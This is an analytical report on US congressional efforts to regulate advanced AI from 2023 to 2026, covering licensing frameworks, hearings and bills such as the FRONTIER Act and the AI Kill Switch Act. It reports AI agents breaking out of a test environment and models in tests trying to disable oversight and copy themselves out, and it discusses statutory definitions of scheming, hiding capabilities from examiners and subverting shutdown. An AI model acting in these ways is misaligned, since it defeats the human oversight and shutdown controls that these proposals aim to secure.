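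Suppose the American lead is six months and both countries would otherwise advance at the same speed. If Congress required a month of outside testing before each release, and developers worked on the next model in the meantime, the lead in released models would fall to five months and stay there. A rule that made all American research 10% slower would do more harm in the long run, because the United States would lose about 1.2 months of progress a year and its entire lead in five years. A six-month pause would eliminate the lead by the time the pause ended.

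In May 2023 Blumenthal and Booker both rejected the proposed six-month halt in training, although they wanted Congress to regulate AI. Their views were close to Johnson's on a moratorium but far from his on compulsory rules. Johnson answered the calls for regulation in 2026 by attacking a moratorium, which many supporters of regulation had never wanted. He had a better reason to raise it than he would have had in 2023, though, because the executives were now asking for a slower pace.

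The argument also assumes that China would not slow down. Trump wrote that President Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. Stan (2026) points out in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that Trump did not say where Xi had announced this. China has required security assessments for many public chatbots since August 2023. Those rules mostly concern political content, so they are weak evidence that China would accept limits on dangerous capabilities, but they do show that the Chinese government already checks developers' products before release.

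An agreement between the United States and China would remove much of the difficulty. Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate one with Xi on the development, testing and use of frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Johnson accepted that the two presidents might "make commitments to one another", but he rejected an international agency to regulate AI. Without inspectors of some kind, each country would have to rely on the other's account of work that is easy to hide.

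Some Republicans disputed that AI safety conflicted with keeping the US lead in AI. John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate majority leader, said of frontier models that "Guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*, 2026). The next day he told reporters that Congress could deal with the more serious threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead" (*Companies warn AI needs to be reined in*, 2026). Senator John Curtis of Utah also broke with Trump and asked for quick hearings with AI executives (KSL, *John Curtis breaks with Trump, calls for AI regulations*, 2026).

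Thune's "in any way" is too strong, because even a month of testing takes time. But some rules might help the United States stay ahead. Kraus gives the example of a bill from Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, that would require advanced chips to carry location tracking so that officials could enforce export controls on China. Companies would have to pay to comply with this regulation. Kraus also suggests, much as Blumenthal argued in 2023, that limits on AI companies might increase public trust and lead more people to use their products, though this is speculative.

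## The Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework of 2023

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their one-page Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. It included both the agency Blumenthal wanted and the lawsuits Hawley wanted. Blumenthal called it a "milestone", and they held a hearing on it four days after the announcement.

### What the senators proposed

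The framework, which Senator Blumenthal's office published, has five parts. The first describes an independent oversight body that would run a licensing scheme. Companies would have to register with it if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have to supply information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting.

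The body could audit companies that applied for licences. It would also report on AI's economic effects, including on employment. Strong conflict-of-interest rules would cover its staff to limit regulatory capture and the "revolving door" between regulators and industry.

The framework's legal accountability section would let both the oversight body and injured people take action against a company whose AI invaded privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harm that courts recognise. Congress would make clear that Section 230 does not apply to AI. It would also ban some harms directly, including non-consensual sexual deepfakes of real people, child sexual abuse material made with AI, and election interference.

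The framework's national security section calls for export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries, and from countries that commit gross human rights violations.

For transparency, developers would have to disclose essential facts about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate the model. Users would have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system. Providers would have to watermark deepfakes or mark them by other technical means, and the oversight body would keep a public database of models and serious incidents.

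The last part covers consumers and children. A company that used AI for an important decision, such as refusing a loan, would have to tell the person affected, who could ask for a human review. People would control how AI systems used their personal data, and Congress would put strict limits on generative AI involving children.

Licences and lawsuits work well together in this framework. A licence applies before release, when nobody can sue yet, and people could still sue if companies captured the agency, which Hawley feared in May. The incident reports would also help people who sue, because a patient given a bad dosage recommendation could cite earlier reports of the same fault.

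The senators did not settle whether a licence would protect a company in court. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that the FDA's full approval of a medical device blocks many state-law claims over its safety. If Congress gave AI licences the same effect, licensing would weaken the lawsuits that Hawley wanted and give companies a much stronger reason to apply.

### How much came from Altman

At the end of the September hearing, Blumenthal said he could tie the framework's proposals to comments by Altman and other witnesses. To check this claim, the table compares Altman's three requests with the framework. Rows marked "added" show provisions absent from the reform lists that Altman, Montgomery and Amodei had given the subcommittee.

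| Request or provision | Who had raised it | What the framework contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency that grants and revokes licences | Altman | An independent body and licences, but no stated power to revoke them | Taken up in part |
| Safety standards that a model must pass before release | Altman | A duty to maintain a testing programme, with no pass mark | Changed |
| Audits by experts outside the company and the agency | Altman | Audits by the oversight body itself | Changed |
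| Licences for high-risk uses | Blumenthal | Registration and licensing, with facial recognition as the example | Added |
| A right to sue, without a Section 230 defence | Hawley | Both, alongside enforcement by the oversight body | Added |
| Bans on particular harms | Several senators | Sexual deepfakes, child abuse material and election interference | Added |
| Disclosure to users and researchers | Blumenthal | Facts about training data and safety, and data for outside researchers | Added |
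| Watermarks | Blumenthal | Watermarks or other technical marking of deepfakes | Added |
| A public record of failures | Blumenthal, who raised a duty to report | A database of models and serious incidents | Added |
| Protection of personal data and children | Hawley | Control over personal data, and strict limits on generative AI involving children | Added |
| Safeguards against capture | Hawley and Marcus | Conflict-of-interest rules for staff | Added |
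| Reports on the economy | Blumenthal, who feared job losses | Monitoring of economic effects, including employment | Added |

The framework also contains other executives' ideas. The right to human review resembles a proposal Montgomery made for IBM, and the export controls partly overlap with Amodei's request for a secure supply chain. Amodei had also asked for public funding for the science of testing, but the senators left that out.

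Altman wanted licences only for future systems approaching artificial general intelligence, but Blumenthal and Hawley gave GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling, as an example of a model that would need one. This was their most important change to his proposal. They also left out the lighter treatment he wanted for start-ups and open-source developers. Their version would therefore have placed a greater initial burden on OpenAI and given small competitors less protection.

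The framework's testing rule is weaker than the one Altman proposed. He wanted models to pass tests before release, whereas the framework makes a licence depend on having a testing programme. A developer could test carefully, discover that its model helps people make a pathogen, and still meet that condition. The senators may have meant a failed test to block release, but they didn't write that into the framework.

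Microsoft had promoted "safety brakes", which Smith said would stop an AI system that controlled the electricity grid if something went wrong. The framework uses the same term for notices to consumers and a right to human review. These are useful if a bank's software refuses someone a loan, but they would not stop a failing system from shutting down a power station.

The framework contains nothing about biological weapons or loss of control, such as AI copying itself, escaping its developer's computers or resisting being switched off. In July, Blumenthal had spoken of all these dangers and wanted the new agency to invest in countermeasures, but the body he proposed six weeks later would only "monitor and report on technological developments". Regulators could still have included these dangers in the tests, but the harms the framework names are much closer to the list Hawley read out in May: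 jobs, privacy, manipulation and elections.

### A developer applies for a licence

Suppose a start-up with 80 employees trains a general-purpose model about as capable as GPT-4 was in 2023 and wants to sell it to hospitals.

1. *Registration.* The company must decide whether its model is "sophisticated". The senators gave an example but no threshold, so the company cannot tell whether computation, test scores or particular abilities count. It also doesn't know whether to register before training or before release.
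2. *Testing.* The company sets up a testing programme. No rule lists the dangers it must look for, says how safe is safe enough, or requires outsiders to run the tests.
3. *Licence.* The oversight body audits the company. It has no deadline for a decision, and the company has no stated right to appeal. The framework does not even state that releasing a model without a licence would be illegal, because the explicit duty is to "register".
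4. *Incident report.* Six months after release, a hospital finds that the model recommended the wrong dose to 40 patients. The company reports the fault. If the body considers the incident "significant", a word the senators did not define, it enters the report in the public database.
5. *Sanction.* The patients sue, and the oversight body brings its own case, perhaps with a state attorney general. But the senators specified no fine and no power to recall the model or withdraw the licence.

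A bill could have turned this outline into anything from a registration form to an approval process like the FDA's for new drugs.

The senators also gave the licensing body no budget, source of income or place in the government. This is a serious omission, even for a one-page plan, because Blumenthal had warned in May against an agency without money and scientists.

A framework is supposed to be incomplete. Blumenthal said he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship" and had circulated it to get comments, and Smith told them it left some questions unanswered "by design". But most of the dispute over licensing is about those questions, and a senator could endorse the framework without taking a position on any of them.

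### The hearing of 12 September 2023

Seven senators attended the hearing, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. The witnesses were Smith of Microsoft, Dally of Nvidia, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University.

Smith gave the clearest endorsement of licensing. He called the framework "a very strong and positive step" and compared a licence for an advanced model to a driving licence. He thought licensing was indispensable for frontier models and some high-risk uses but could not deal with every problem. For example, the FDA would still approve drugs, so it would need people who could assess AI. He also wanted the senators' framework to cover using AI to improve public services.

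Dally was more guarded, accepting that AI services in high-risk sectors "could be subject to enhanced licensing" when necessary but wanting lighter rules elsewhere. He doubted that any country could control the creation of models, because developers could train them in a data centre anywhere and carry even a very large one on a USB drive, so he thought governments should regulate how people use them. When Dally called uncontrollable AI science fiction, Blumenthal replied that science fiction "has a way of coming true". Dally proposed keeping a person between the model and anything that could cause grievous harm.

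This works for a model that recommends a medical treatment, because a doctor can reject the advice, but it works less well for agents, which people use because they can act without asking for approval at each step.

Hartzog warned that the usual proposals for regulating AI were half measures. He thought audits, assessments and certifications were necessary, but said companies turned such procedures into "box-checking exercises". He had the same doubts about transparency, efforts to reduce bias and ethical principles. He argued that even a perfectly fair surveillance system would give powerful people a better tool for controlling everyone else.

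Hartzog wanted Congress to regulate how companies design AI systems, impose duties of loyalty and care, and prohibit some uses. His approach differed from the framework's on facial recognition, which Blumenthal and Hawley gave as an example of something to license. Hartzog wanted to ban biometric surveillance in public places, including identifying people by their faces, whereas a licence would set out how companies could do it legally. Still, he praised the senators for using many tools, and the right to sue in their framework partly addresses his complaint that procedures cannot replace liability.

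Hirono did not know what a full measure would look like for a technology that anyone could use for almost anything. Smith agreed that they needed to define it. Hartzog later defined a half measure as a necessary but insufficient step that gives people the impression they have done enough while leaving companies' financial incentives alone.

Ossoff asked whether the licence would cover training a model, selling access to it or using it in a product. Smith said it should mostly be a licence to deploy. He compared the developer to Boeing, which needs the Federal Aviation Administration to certify a new aircraft before an airline can fly it. A developer might also have to notify an independent authority when a training run began and ended.

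Smith's answer would spare researchers from asking permission for every experiment, but it would not cover harm that a model caused before deployment. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, and a licence required only for release would not have stopped them. Officials might at least have known where to look if they had been notified of the training run.

Ossoff also asked whether the law should cover the most powerful models at any given time or every model above a fixed level of capability. Smith admitted that this was difficult. He imagined an academic whose open-source model did only four things well, compared with 10,000 for GPT-4, but could help someone create the next pandemic virus. He also did not want licences to be so hard to get that only a few big companies could obtain them. The framework might not require the academic to register, because it places that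 duty on "companies".

Ossoff also worried about international enforcement. Once someone had trained a dangerous model, finding every copy might require a level of surveillance he thought inconceivable. Hartzog shared his concern for privacy and said that no government could capture the whole chain of AI development. Smith thought that like-minded governments could cooperate, and he pointed to the rule that banks must know who their customers are. That rule helps catch some criminals without requiring officials to watch every payment, but banks can also freeze accounts, and there is no equivalent way to block a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

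Hawley spent much of his time asking about children. Microsoft let 13-year-olds use its Bing chatbot, which had told a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. Smith would not promise to raise the minimum age, and argued that a chatbot could help a pupil learn algebra. When Hawley asked why parents should trust Microsoft, Smith replied, "That's why you have a licensing obligation," and Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed yet.

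Hawley also pressed Smith on Microsoft's research centres in China and job losses at drive-through restaurants. Klobuchar asked about election deepfakes and payment for local news, and Blackburn asked about Chinese influence campaigns. Smith had just endorsed a licence for the most advanced models, but senators other than Blumenthal and Ossoff hardly examined it.

Kennedy thought the Senate was nowhere near ready to write "a bill that looks like somebody designed it on purpose", and he expected "baby steps". Under his own proposal with Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, consumers would simply be told when they were seeing AI-generated content and who owned the system.

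### Objections to licensing models

Techdirt's *Two Of The Absolute Worst Senators On Tech Policy Team Up* mocked the plan as "an awful lot of government control, state power, and licenses". Open-source developers, who publish software for anyone to use and change, also objected to licensing. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the open-source AI group fast.ai, argued in July 2023 that strict model licensing would concentrate power in a few companies and governments. He added that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model's safety in advance, because it depends on what people later do with the model. Like IBM, he preferred to regulate how models are used.

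The export controls could also cause problems for these developers. If Congress bars the transfer of advanced models to China, it isn't clear how anyone could legally publish one on the internet, where people in China could download it. The senators did not include an exemption for open models.

Smith's hypothetical virus model is the best reply to Howard. If a published model helps people make a pathogen, officials enforcing a rule about uses cannot act until someone tries to make one, and the developer cannot recall the model. Microsoft was trying to build controls into its data centres so that open models could run there safely. But the controls would help only there, and someone could easily avoid them by carrying a model elsewhere on a USB drive, as in Dally's example.

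The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in June 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. As training gets cheaper, more people can build a model of any given ability, so an agency would have to police more and more developers. A threshold fixed at GPT-4's level would have covered very few developers in 2023 but many more by 2026.

Supporters of licensing replied that officials could move the threshold. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, suggested adjusting it for improvements in training methods, so that licensing would depend on a model's capability and not just the amount of computation. The group also wanted quick exemptions for models that clearly posed no catastrophic risk, such as fraud-detection software. This would spare many small developers. But if a dangerous ability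 came to require less computation, raising the threshold would exempt the very models that worried the regulator.

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues studied licensing, disclosure, registration and auditing, and warned that a proposed rule may not fit the harm that prompted it. The framework is open to this criticism because a licence for the most capable models would do little about sexual deepfakes, which people can make with models much less capable than GPT-4. The separate bans and the right to sue are better remedies for that harm. A licence for frontier models makes much more sense for biological weapons or loss of control, but the senators did not name those dangers.

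Some of the framework's supporters found the same gaps as its critics. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that officials would have to define safety, responsibility and harm before they could license anyone properly. It offered its work on a database of AI accidents as a starting point. The Center for AI Policy wanted the licensing body to assess a model's "controllability", including whether it could copy itself or deceive people. This would have extended the scheme to cover loss of control without changing its basic design.

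### The bill that Blumenthal promised

At the September hearing, Blumenthal said, "Make no mistake, there will be regulation." Inside Privacy reported that he told the news site CTInsider he hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" ready by the end of 2023.

Blumenthal and Hawley did not introduce the promised licensing bill in 2023, and apparently still had not done so as of early December 2026. In September 2025, Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) said they had backed the framework in the previous Congress, but mentioned no resulting licensing bill. The evaluation bill would keep an advanced model off the market until it met federal safety criteria, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), so it preserved much of the purpose of a licence.

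Neither senator seems to have explained publicly why no licensing bill followed. In a September 2026 letter that Solender obtained, they asked congressional leaders for a vote on the evaluation bill, writing, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

Lawmakers pursued other parts of the framework in separate bills. The Section 230 provision was already in the bill that Cruz blocked in December 2023. On the day of the September hearing, Klobuchar, Hawley, Coons and Senator Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, introduced a ban on deceptive AI content in elections. Congress did act on sexual deepfakes in 2025 by passing the Take It Down Act, the kind of small step Kennedy had expected.

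Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft from Senate negotiators that would also let the government block unsafe models, but without Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing scheme. The draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies. It would override state AI laws, whereas the 2023 framework had proposed giving state attorneys general a role in enforcement.

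## The federal bills that followed the framework

Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing framework remained an outline, but members of both chambers wrote bills that covered some of the same ground. The earliest bills had little to do with loss of control. By July 2026, House members were proposing to define loss of control in law and to let officials shut down a system that escaped its developer's control. None of the proposals in the table had become law by early December 2026.

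| Proposal | Models covered | Tests | Who decides | Can officials block a release? | Penalty | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thune–Klobuchar, S.3312 (November 2023) | Systems used for important decisions or critical infrastructure | Companies certify their own | Commerce Department | Only after a deliberate violation | Up to $300,000, or twice the value of the transaction | Committee approved it, 31 July 2024; no floor vote |
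| Cantwell–Young, S.4178 (April 2024) | None compulsorily | Voluntary | AI Safety Institute, within NIST | No | None | Committee approved it, 31 July 2024; no floor vote |
| Romney group, S.5616 (December 2024) | The largest frontier models | Help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons | New office in the Commerce Department | Yes | Fines | Referred to committee, December 2024 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal, S.2938 (September 2025) | Above 10²⁶ operations | Loss of control, scheming, weapons and other risks | Energy Department | Yes, if the developer does not take part in testing | At least $1 million a day | Referred to committee, 29 September 2025 |
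| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July 2026) | Above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for big spenders | Outside assessment of the largest developers | Licensed assessors and the Commerce Department | Only in an emergency | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Referred to two House committees, 23 July 2026 |
| Lieu–Moran AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Models that cost over $100 million in computing, from companies earning $500 million from them | None | Department of Homeland Security | After an incident | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | Introduced in the House, 23 July 2026 |
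| Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act (September 2026) | Advanced models sold in the United States | None described | The developer | Yes, if the model has no switch | No sale without a switch | Paul blocked it, 16 September 2026 |
| Senate Commerce draft (September 2026) | The most advanced models | In dispute | In dispute | Yes, subject to a court challenge | Unpublished | In negotiation, without a published text, on 14 September 2026 |
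| Disclosure measure (September 2026) | Certain AI companies | Disclosure instead | Federal Trade Commission | No such power announced | Enforcement by the commission | Sponsors announced it, 24 September 2026 |

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. Developers had to report training runs above that size to the government until Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about 145 days to reach the threshold.

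### Bills from 2023 and 2024

Thune and Klobuchar's bill, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, resembled IBM's plan much more than Altman's. It set companies' duties according to what an AI system was used for. A company using AI in decisions about housing, jobs or credit would have had to send the Commerce Department reports on it. For riskier uses, such as running critical infrastructure, the company would have had to assess the risks and certify that its own tests met federal standards.

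Self-certification was weaker than any of Altman's three requests, because he wanted outsiders to judge whether a model had passed. The bill also did little about dangerous models that nobody had yet used for a listed purpose.

Cantwell and Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in April 2024. It would have given a permanent legal basis to the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up within NIST to develop tests for advanced models. Amodei had asked for almost exactly this kind of public work on the science of testing and had suggested NIST as the overseer. But he wanted the tests to be compulsory, and the bill let companies decline them.

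The Senate Commerce Committee approved both bills on 31 July 2024. Neither got a vote in the full Senate, and both died when that Congress ended. Cantwell later complained that seven bills had stalled, presumably including these two.

A third effort came much closer to licensing. In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, both Republicans, published a framework with Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, and Angus King, a Maine independent. It covered only the danger that a frontier model could help someone build biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons, and it proposed requiring developers to get a licence before releasing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The senators attributed the concern to experts in government, industry and academia. The framework echoes Amodei's July 2023 warning without citing it, and it leaves out the danger that a model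 might act on its own.

On 19 December 2024 the group introduced a bill based on the framework, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review a frontier model's safeguards before release, with the power to block the release. This was closer to what Altman asked for in 2023 than anything in Blumenthal and Hawley's outline, which set no standard that models had to meet. The bill had almost no chance of passing, because the Congress had 15 days left and Romney was retiring, and no committee voted on it.

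### Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up a programme for testing advanced AI systems. The Energy Department is a plausible choice. Its national laboratories design nuclear weapons and run some of the world's fastest supercomputers, so their staff are used to classified technical work.

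The bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with no exemption for small companies. In 2023 the two senators had named GPT-4 as a model that should need a licence. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the new threshold. The senators had therefore moved towards Altman's view that the strictest rules should apply only to more powerful systems. At least one model, xAI's Grok 3, had probably exceeded the threshold by the time they introduced the bill.

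The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Altman told Ossoff in 2023 that officials would have to lower any compute threshold as training methods improved. Under this bill, each adjustment would need votes in both chambers and the president's signature, so the threshold would probably go out of date.

A developer's duties would begin when it started a training run. It would have to take part in the programme and, on request, hand over materials that could include:

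- the system's underlying code
- the data used to train it
- the model weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves
- the software that runs the model
- details of its training and design

Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model. In 2023 Amodei worried that a criminal group or a foreign state would steal a finished model. A government office that held the weights of every frontier model would be an obvious target for such a theft. The testing would be classified, but the bill contains no rules for storing what developers hand over.

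No one could release an advanced system without meeting these duties. "Release" here includes selling access to a model and publishing it for anyone to download, but not using it inside the company. A violation would cost at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August 2026. The minimum fine would be about 0.6% of that, which a company in a close race might be willing to pay for a while.

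This bill sets no safety criteria for models to meet, although Nextgov/FCW described it as keeping advanced models off the market until they met federal criteria. If the department's testers found that a model gave useful help with making a pathogen, they would have to give the developer a formal report identifying the risk, and they could recommend ways to contain it. The developer could then release the model the next day without breaking this law. The 2023 framework had the same gap.

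The bill also sets no starting date for its ban on release, so the ban would apply as soon as the bill became law, but the testing programme might not exist for another 90 days. It is unclear whether a developer could legally release anything in the meantime.

### Loss of control and superintelligence in the 2025 bill

The biggest change from the framework is in the definitions. The 2023 outline did not mention an AI system escaping human control, but the 2025 bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as any of seven kinds of behaviour. In one, a system "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms". In another, it "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". The last is a catch-all for a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

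Part of this definition is far too broad. It covers a chatbot that answers in English after its operator told it to use French, because the chatbot has deviated from a rule. The definition would be unworkable if each such lapse brought a fine, but this bill uses it only to set what the department looks for in tests, so the breadth does limited harm.

The bill separately lists "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives the people in charge of it, for instance by "hiding its true capabilities and objectives". A model that hid an ability from its examiners could pass a test it should fail.

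To count as "artificial superintelligence", a system must have three characteristics or be easy to modify to have them. It can work by itself for long periods towards broad goals, it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", and it might be able to change itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight". The word "match" makes this definition broader than that of most writers on the subject, who usually mean a system far better than people at nearly everything. Much of what Altman called artificial general intelligence in 2023 would qualify.

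The incidents that the department must test for also include a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets, which are similar to the concerns Hawley listed in May 2023. It is hard to see how a laboratory could measure a model's effect on the labour market before anyone has used it.

The bill omits other parts of the framework. It would put the testing programme in a department whose head the president can dismiss, whereas the framework had called for an independent body. It has no conflict-of-interest rules for the testers, although Hawley had worried about regulatory capture since the first hearing. The right to sue and the protections for children moved into separate bills.

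The bill leaves licensing to a report, which the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress within 360 days of the bill becoming law and update every year. The report must set out a detailed plan for permanent oversight and use the test results to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. It must also cover the monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and assess whether oversight needs a new agency or more money. The programme itself would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill, whose lead sponsor is a Republican, would also require the department to develop options for managing superintelligence if it seemed likely, "including potential nationalization".

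There is a good case for testing models before proposing a licence. Amodei and Russell both said in 2023 that the science was immature, and after a year of testing a regulator would know more about what the licence should require. But a year is a long time in AI development, and Congress would then have to pass a second law.

The bill requires the plan for permanent oversight to discuss "self-replication capabilities", which is very close to Altman's example of a model that copies itself and escapes. Bengio and Russell had also raised this danger, and the Center for AI Policy had urged the senators in 2023 to test for it. The bill names no executive, and its text doesn't show whose warning the drafters had in mind.

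The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired and which had contributed little to the warnings or the licensing framework. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the bill as a proposal in February 2026, and the sponsors were still asking for a vote that September.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, worked with Trahan on a more elaborate proposal. They published a long discussion draft in June 2026, which Obernolte's office announced in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*. On 23 July they introduced part of it as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with two more sponsors from each party.

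The duties increase with the size of the developer:

- Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model when it releases it, including any risk assessments, and must tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents within 72 hours.
- Over the preceding three years, a "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must also register, publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow that plan and pay for an independent audit every year.
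- A "very large" developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire a licensed outside organisation to judge, at least every six months, whether its safeguards are good enough.

Altman had asked for government licences for developers and audits by outside experts. The FRONTIER Act would license the auditors instead. This would need far fewer government scientists, which partly answers Blumenthal's worry that companies would outmatch a new agency. Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, points out that the annual audit checks only whether a large developer has followed its plan, while the licensed assessors judge whether the safeguards work. Without the assessors, a developer could write an undemanding plan and follow it, although the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements.

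Lori Trahan's office says in *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) that assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is much weaker than it appears. On a simple reading, a model that brings $200 billion a year in benefits and has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage would pass, because its expected damage is $100 billion a year. The original limit for nuclear reactors that Russell described, one major core accident in 10,000 years, was a hundred times stricter than that 1% annual chance.

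Developers would choose and pay their assessors, which gives assessors a reason to go easy on them. To guard against this, the bill requires assessors to show that they are independent of the industry, and Congress's audit agency to report every year on whether they are. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But the bill makes assessors immune from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe, so lawsuits by injured people would add little of the pressure that Hawley wanted from the courts.

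A developer would not need approval for an ordinary release. A bad assessment would not automatically stop a release, although the department's rules could require some corrections. The power to block applies only to an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by helping with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or other crime without real human oversight, or by "evading control" of its developer or user.

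In that situation, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals if the danger continued. The order would normally also cover modified copies and later models trained largely on the original's output, so a company could not avoid the order by renaming the model. Defying it would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face ten years in prison.

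The FRONTIER Act would also bar federal officials, including the president, from using any other law to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This mattered in July 2026 because the Commerce Department had recently used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models. Under the act, officials would have to put their reasons in writing and defend a final order in court.

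Officials could raise the compute and spending thresholds but could not lower them. This would protect small developers from a regulator that keeps expanding its reach. But the law would not cover a dangerous model if better methods let someone train it with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is the problem Altman had described to Ossoff. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would at least let Congress lower the threshold by approving the Energy Secretary's proposal.

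The sponsors cited a recent event rather than an executive's warning. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced, with no later action listed as of September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

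### The Lieu–Moran kill switch

On the same day, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the narrower *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require any company that earned at least $500 million from the most expensive models in the previous year to be able to stop a model running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. If something went wrong, the Department of Homeland Security could order the company to take any of these steps.

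Four kinds of incident would allow such an order: interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control. Concealment and loss of control would qualify even if no one was hurt. Officials could therefore act sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, which requires them to find an imminent danger to more than 50 people or $1 billion in property. The company could appeal to the department within 48 hours and later to a federal court, but would have to obey the order in the meantime unless a court intervened.

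The bill requires no safety tests before release and no tests of the shutdown mechanism. Inspectors would check a company's compliance only after a shutdown order, so the government might not discover that the mechanism was faulty until it needed it. Homeland Security could perhaps fix this in its rules.

A shutdown order also does little to stop an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own computers, because the developer can shut down only its own copy. In an article republished by his office, Ted Lieu acknowledged that his bill as written would not affect such models.

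*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors' announcement from Ted Lieu's office, gave Anthropic's models with advanced hacking abilities and the attack on Hugging Face as reasons for the bill. It also cited a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. It quoted no company executive. One supporter, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, mentioned controlled tests in which models had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. In 2023, Altman had proposed testing whether models could copy themselves, so his warning became part of the argument for the bill, although the announcement didn't name him.

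Lieu told Politico that the attack made his bill urgent (*House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). But the text on his website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the attack cannot have inspired this version. It probably helped him promote the bill.

### How the bills would have treated the July attack

The attack is still a useful test of the legal language, because it began inside OpenAI's own test environment.

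Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, a developer's duties start with training, so the Energy Department might have tested the models beforehand and perhaps spotted the danger. But the bill does not require incident reports, and its ban on release would not have stopped OpenAI from running the agents internally.

The FRONTIER Act would have given OpenAI 72 hours to report once it had good reason to believe it had lost control of a model. The bill lists "loss of control" as a reportable incident but, unlike the other two bills, does not define it, so lawyers would probably argue over when an agent that exceeds its instructions is out of control. The Commerce Secretary could have suspended the models only after finding that they threatened a much larger disaster than the attack.

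The Kill Switch Act defines loss of control most precisely, as a model pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by subverting a shutdown mechanism or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Under the Act, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report, which is slow for an attack by software, but the government could have ordered a shutdown without waiting for deaths.

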